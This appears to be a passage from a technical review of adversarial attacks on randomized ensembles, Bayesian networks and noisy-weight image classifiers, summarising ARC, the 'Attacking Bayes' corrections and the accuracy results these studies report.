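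*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) explains how the usual adaptive attack can miss a move that would fool the target. The attack follows the gradient of the average loss over the networks. Suppose the target chooses between two linear classifiers with equal probability. Their boundaries are both at a distance of 1 from the image, in perpendicular directions, and the attacker may move 1.2. A move straight towards either boundary crosses it and fools the target half the time. The average gradient points midway between these two directions, so a move of 1.2 along it covers only 0.85 towards each boundary and fools neither classifier.

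Their own attack, ARC, goes through the networks in order, starting with the one the target uses most. For each network, ARC moves the perturbation just far enough in the direction that fools that network, and keeps the change if the target's expected accuracy doesn't rise. For linear two-class classifiers that all label the original input correctly, they prove that ARC finds an adversarial perturbation whenever one exists within the limit. The average-loss attack has no such guarantee. For deep networks, ARC relies on repeated linear approximations, so the proof doesn't apply.

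Dbouk and Shanbhag retested the method of Pinot and colleagues with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 (4/255 on ImageNet). SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers. Accuracy under attack was:

| Dataset and network | Single adversarially trained network | Random pair, average-loss attack | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-20 | 53.55% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
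| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

The pair looked much more robust than the single network under the average-loss attack but was less robust under ARC. Restarting the average-loss attack from ten random points didn't make it more effective. Dbouk and Shanbhag also varied how often the target used each network, and found that the target was most robust under ARC when it always used the first network, which makes it deterministic.

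This doesn't refute the theorem of Pinot and colleagues. The experiments don't penalize the attacker for altering an image, and the trained second network isn't necessarily the best response that the theorem requires. Dbouk and Shanbhag still consider random ensembles promising because each query runs only one network, but they call for better training methods and provable guarantees.

### Switching between ResNet18 and stochastic networks

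Tan and colleagues proposed a similar defence after finding that adversarial images transferred poorly between architectures. Their target switches at random between ResNet18 and one or both of two stochastic networks, the LeNet version and the stochastic binarized network. BIM at 32/255 succeeded less often against all three mixtures than against the individual networks. The drop was larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, and they call the effect partial hardening.

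The test was white-box, even though the defence was meant for black-box settings. BIM used the mean gradient across the networks, so it may have had the weakness that Dbouk and Shanbhag describe. The published transfer rates suggest how well a simpler attack on ResNet18 alone would do. On CIFAR-10, images made this way fooled ResNet18 every time, the LeNet version on 34% of submissions and the stochastic binarized network on 41%. If the target picks its networks equally often, these images would fool the pair of ResNet18 and LeNet on 67% of submissions, the pair of ResNet18 and the binarized network on 71%, and the mixture of all three on 58%. If BIM succeeded less often than this, it hadn't found the best attack. Tan and colleagues give their results only as a bar chart, so an exact comparison isn't possible.

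Resubmission weakens this defence too. An image that fools only ResNet18 would fool a pair half the time, and submitting it five times would give a 97% chance of at least one success.

### Bayesian networks under strong attack

Several researchers had claimed that Bayesian networks, which draw their weights from a learned distribution, resist adversarial examples without special training. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) examined the code behind four papers that made this claim and found errors in all of them.

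One common error was to apply softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, twice when computing the loss. Another was numerical, as some networks produced scores so large that the computed gradients were zero for many images, and the attack barely changed those images. After Feng and colleagues corrected the code, accuracy under 40 steps of PGD on MNIST fell from a reported 97.0% to 2.2% for one kind of Bayesian network and from 93.8% to 0.1% for another.

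They then trained their own networks and attacked the averaged prediction, using ten draws of the weights at each step. Each network classified the finished images by averaging 100 new draws. For a small convolutional network, the results were:

| How the network gets its weights | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, PGD | FashionMNIST, no attack | FashionMNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99.3% | 0.6% | 92.3% | 6.7% |
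| Dropout at prediction time | 99.4% | 0.5% | 93.0% | 5.4% |
| Parameter-space variational inference | 99.2% | 0.6% | 92.6% | 5.5% |
| Function-space variational inference | 99.3% | 0.6% | 92.6% | 5.5% |
| Ordinary training (deterministic) | 99.3% | 1.1% | 92.3% | 8.0% |

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples the weights most faithfully but is practical only for small networks. The two variational methods fit a simpler distribution. None of the Bayesian networks did better than the deterministic one. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, three kinds of Bayesian ResNet-18 and the deterministic version all kept between 4% and 5% accuracy.

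The perturbation limits were large, at 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on FashionMNIST, and could have hidden small differences in the distance to the decision boundary. But Feng and colleagues also tested smaller perturbations and found no significant difference, so Bayesian averaging doesn't seem to move the boundary much.

A one-step attack gave a different impression, leaving the Bayesian versions of the small network with 14% to 33% accuracy on FashionMNIST, depending on the method. The accuracies of around 40% that Däubener and Fischer measured with a one-step attack are therefore weak evidence about how far away the boundary is.

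An attack has to match how the target produces its predictions. Feng and colleagues recommend attacking the loss of the average prediction, which suits a target that averages its scores before classifying an input. The ensembles of Dbouk and Shanbhag use one network at a time, so an attack on the average can fail against them.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether a Bayesian network could filter out adversarial images by rejecting those it was uncertain about. PGD made the networks so confident in the adversarial images that they tended to reject unaltered ones first.

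### Noise in the weights

Khan, Sha and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Determinism in Neural Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks that draw every weight from a normal distribution with a learned mean and variance. They report high robustness, but the variances shrank during training and the network then no longer resisted attacks consistently. They therefore set a minimum variance and raised it each time accuracy stopped improving.

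The loss of robustness as the noise faded fits Khan and colleagues' explanation that random weights keep the attacker from finding the smallest change that works. If training with noise had moved the boundary far from the images, we would expect some robustness to remain. Khan and colleagues used a one-step gradient attack, DeepFool (which looks for a short path to the boundary) and a black-box attack that changes a few pixels at a time. In their standard form, none of these averages over the target's random draws. An attack on the averaged prediction, like the one Feng and colleagues used, would show whether the boundary had also moved.
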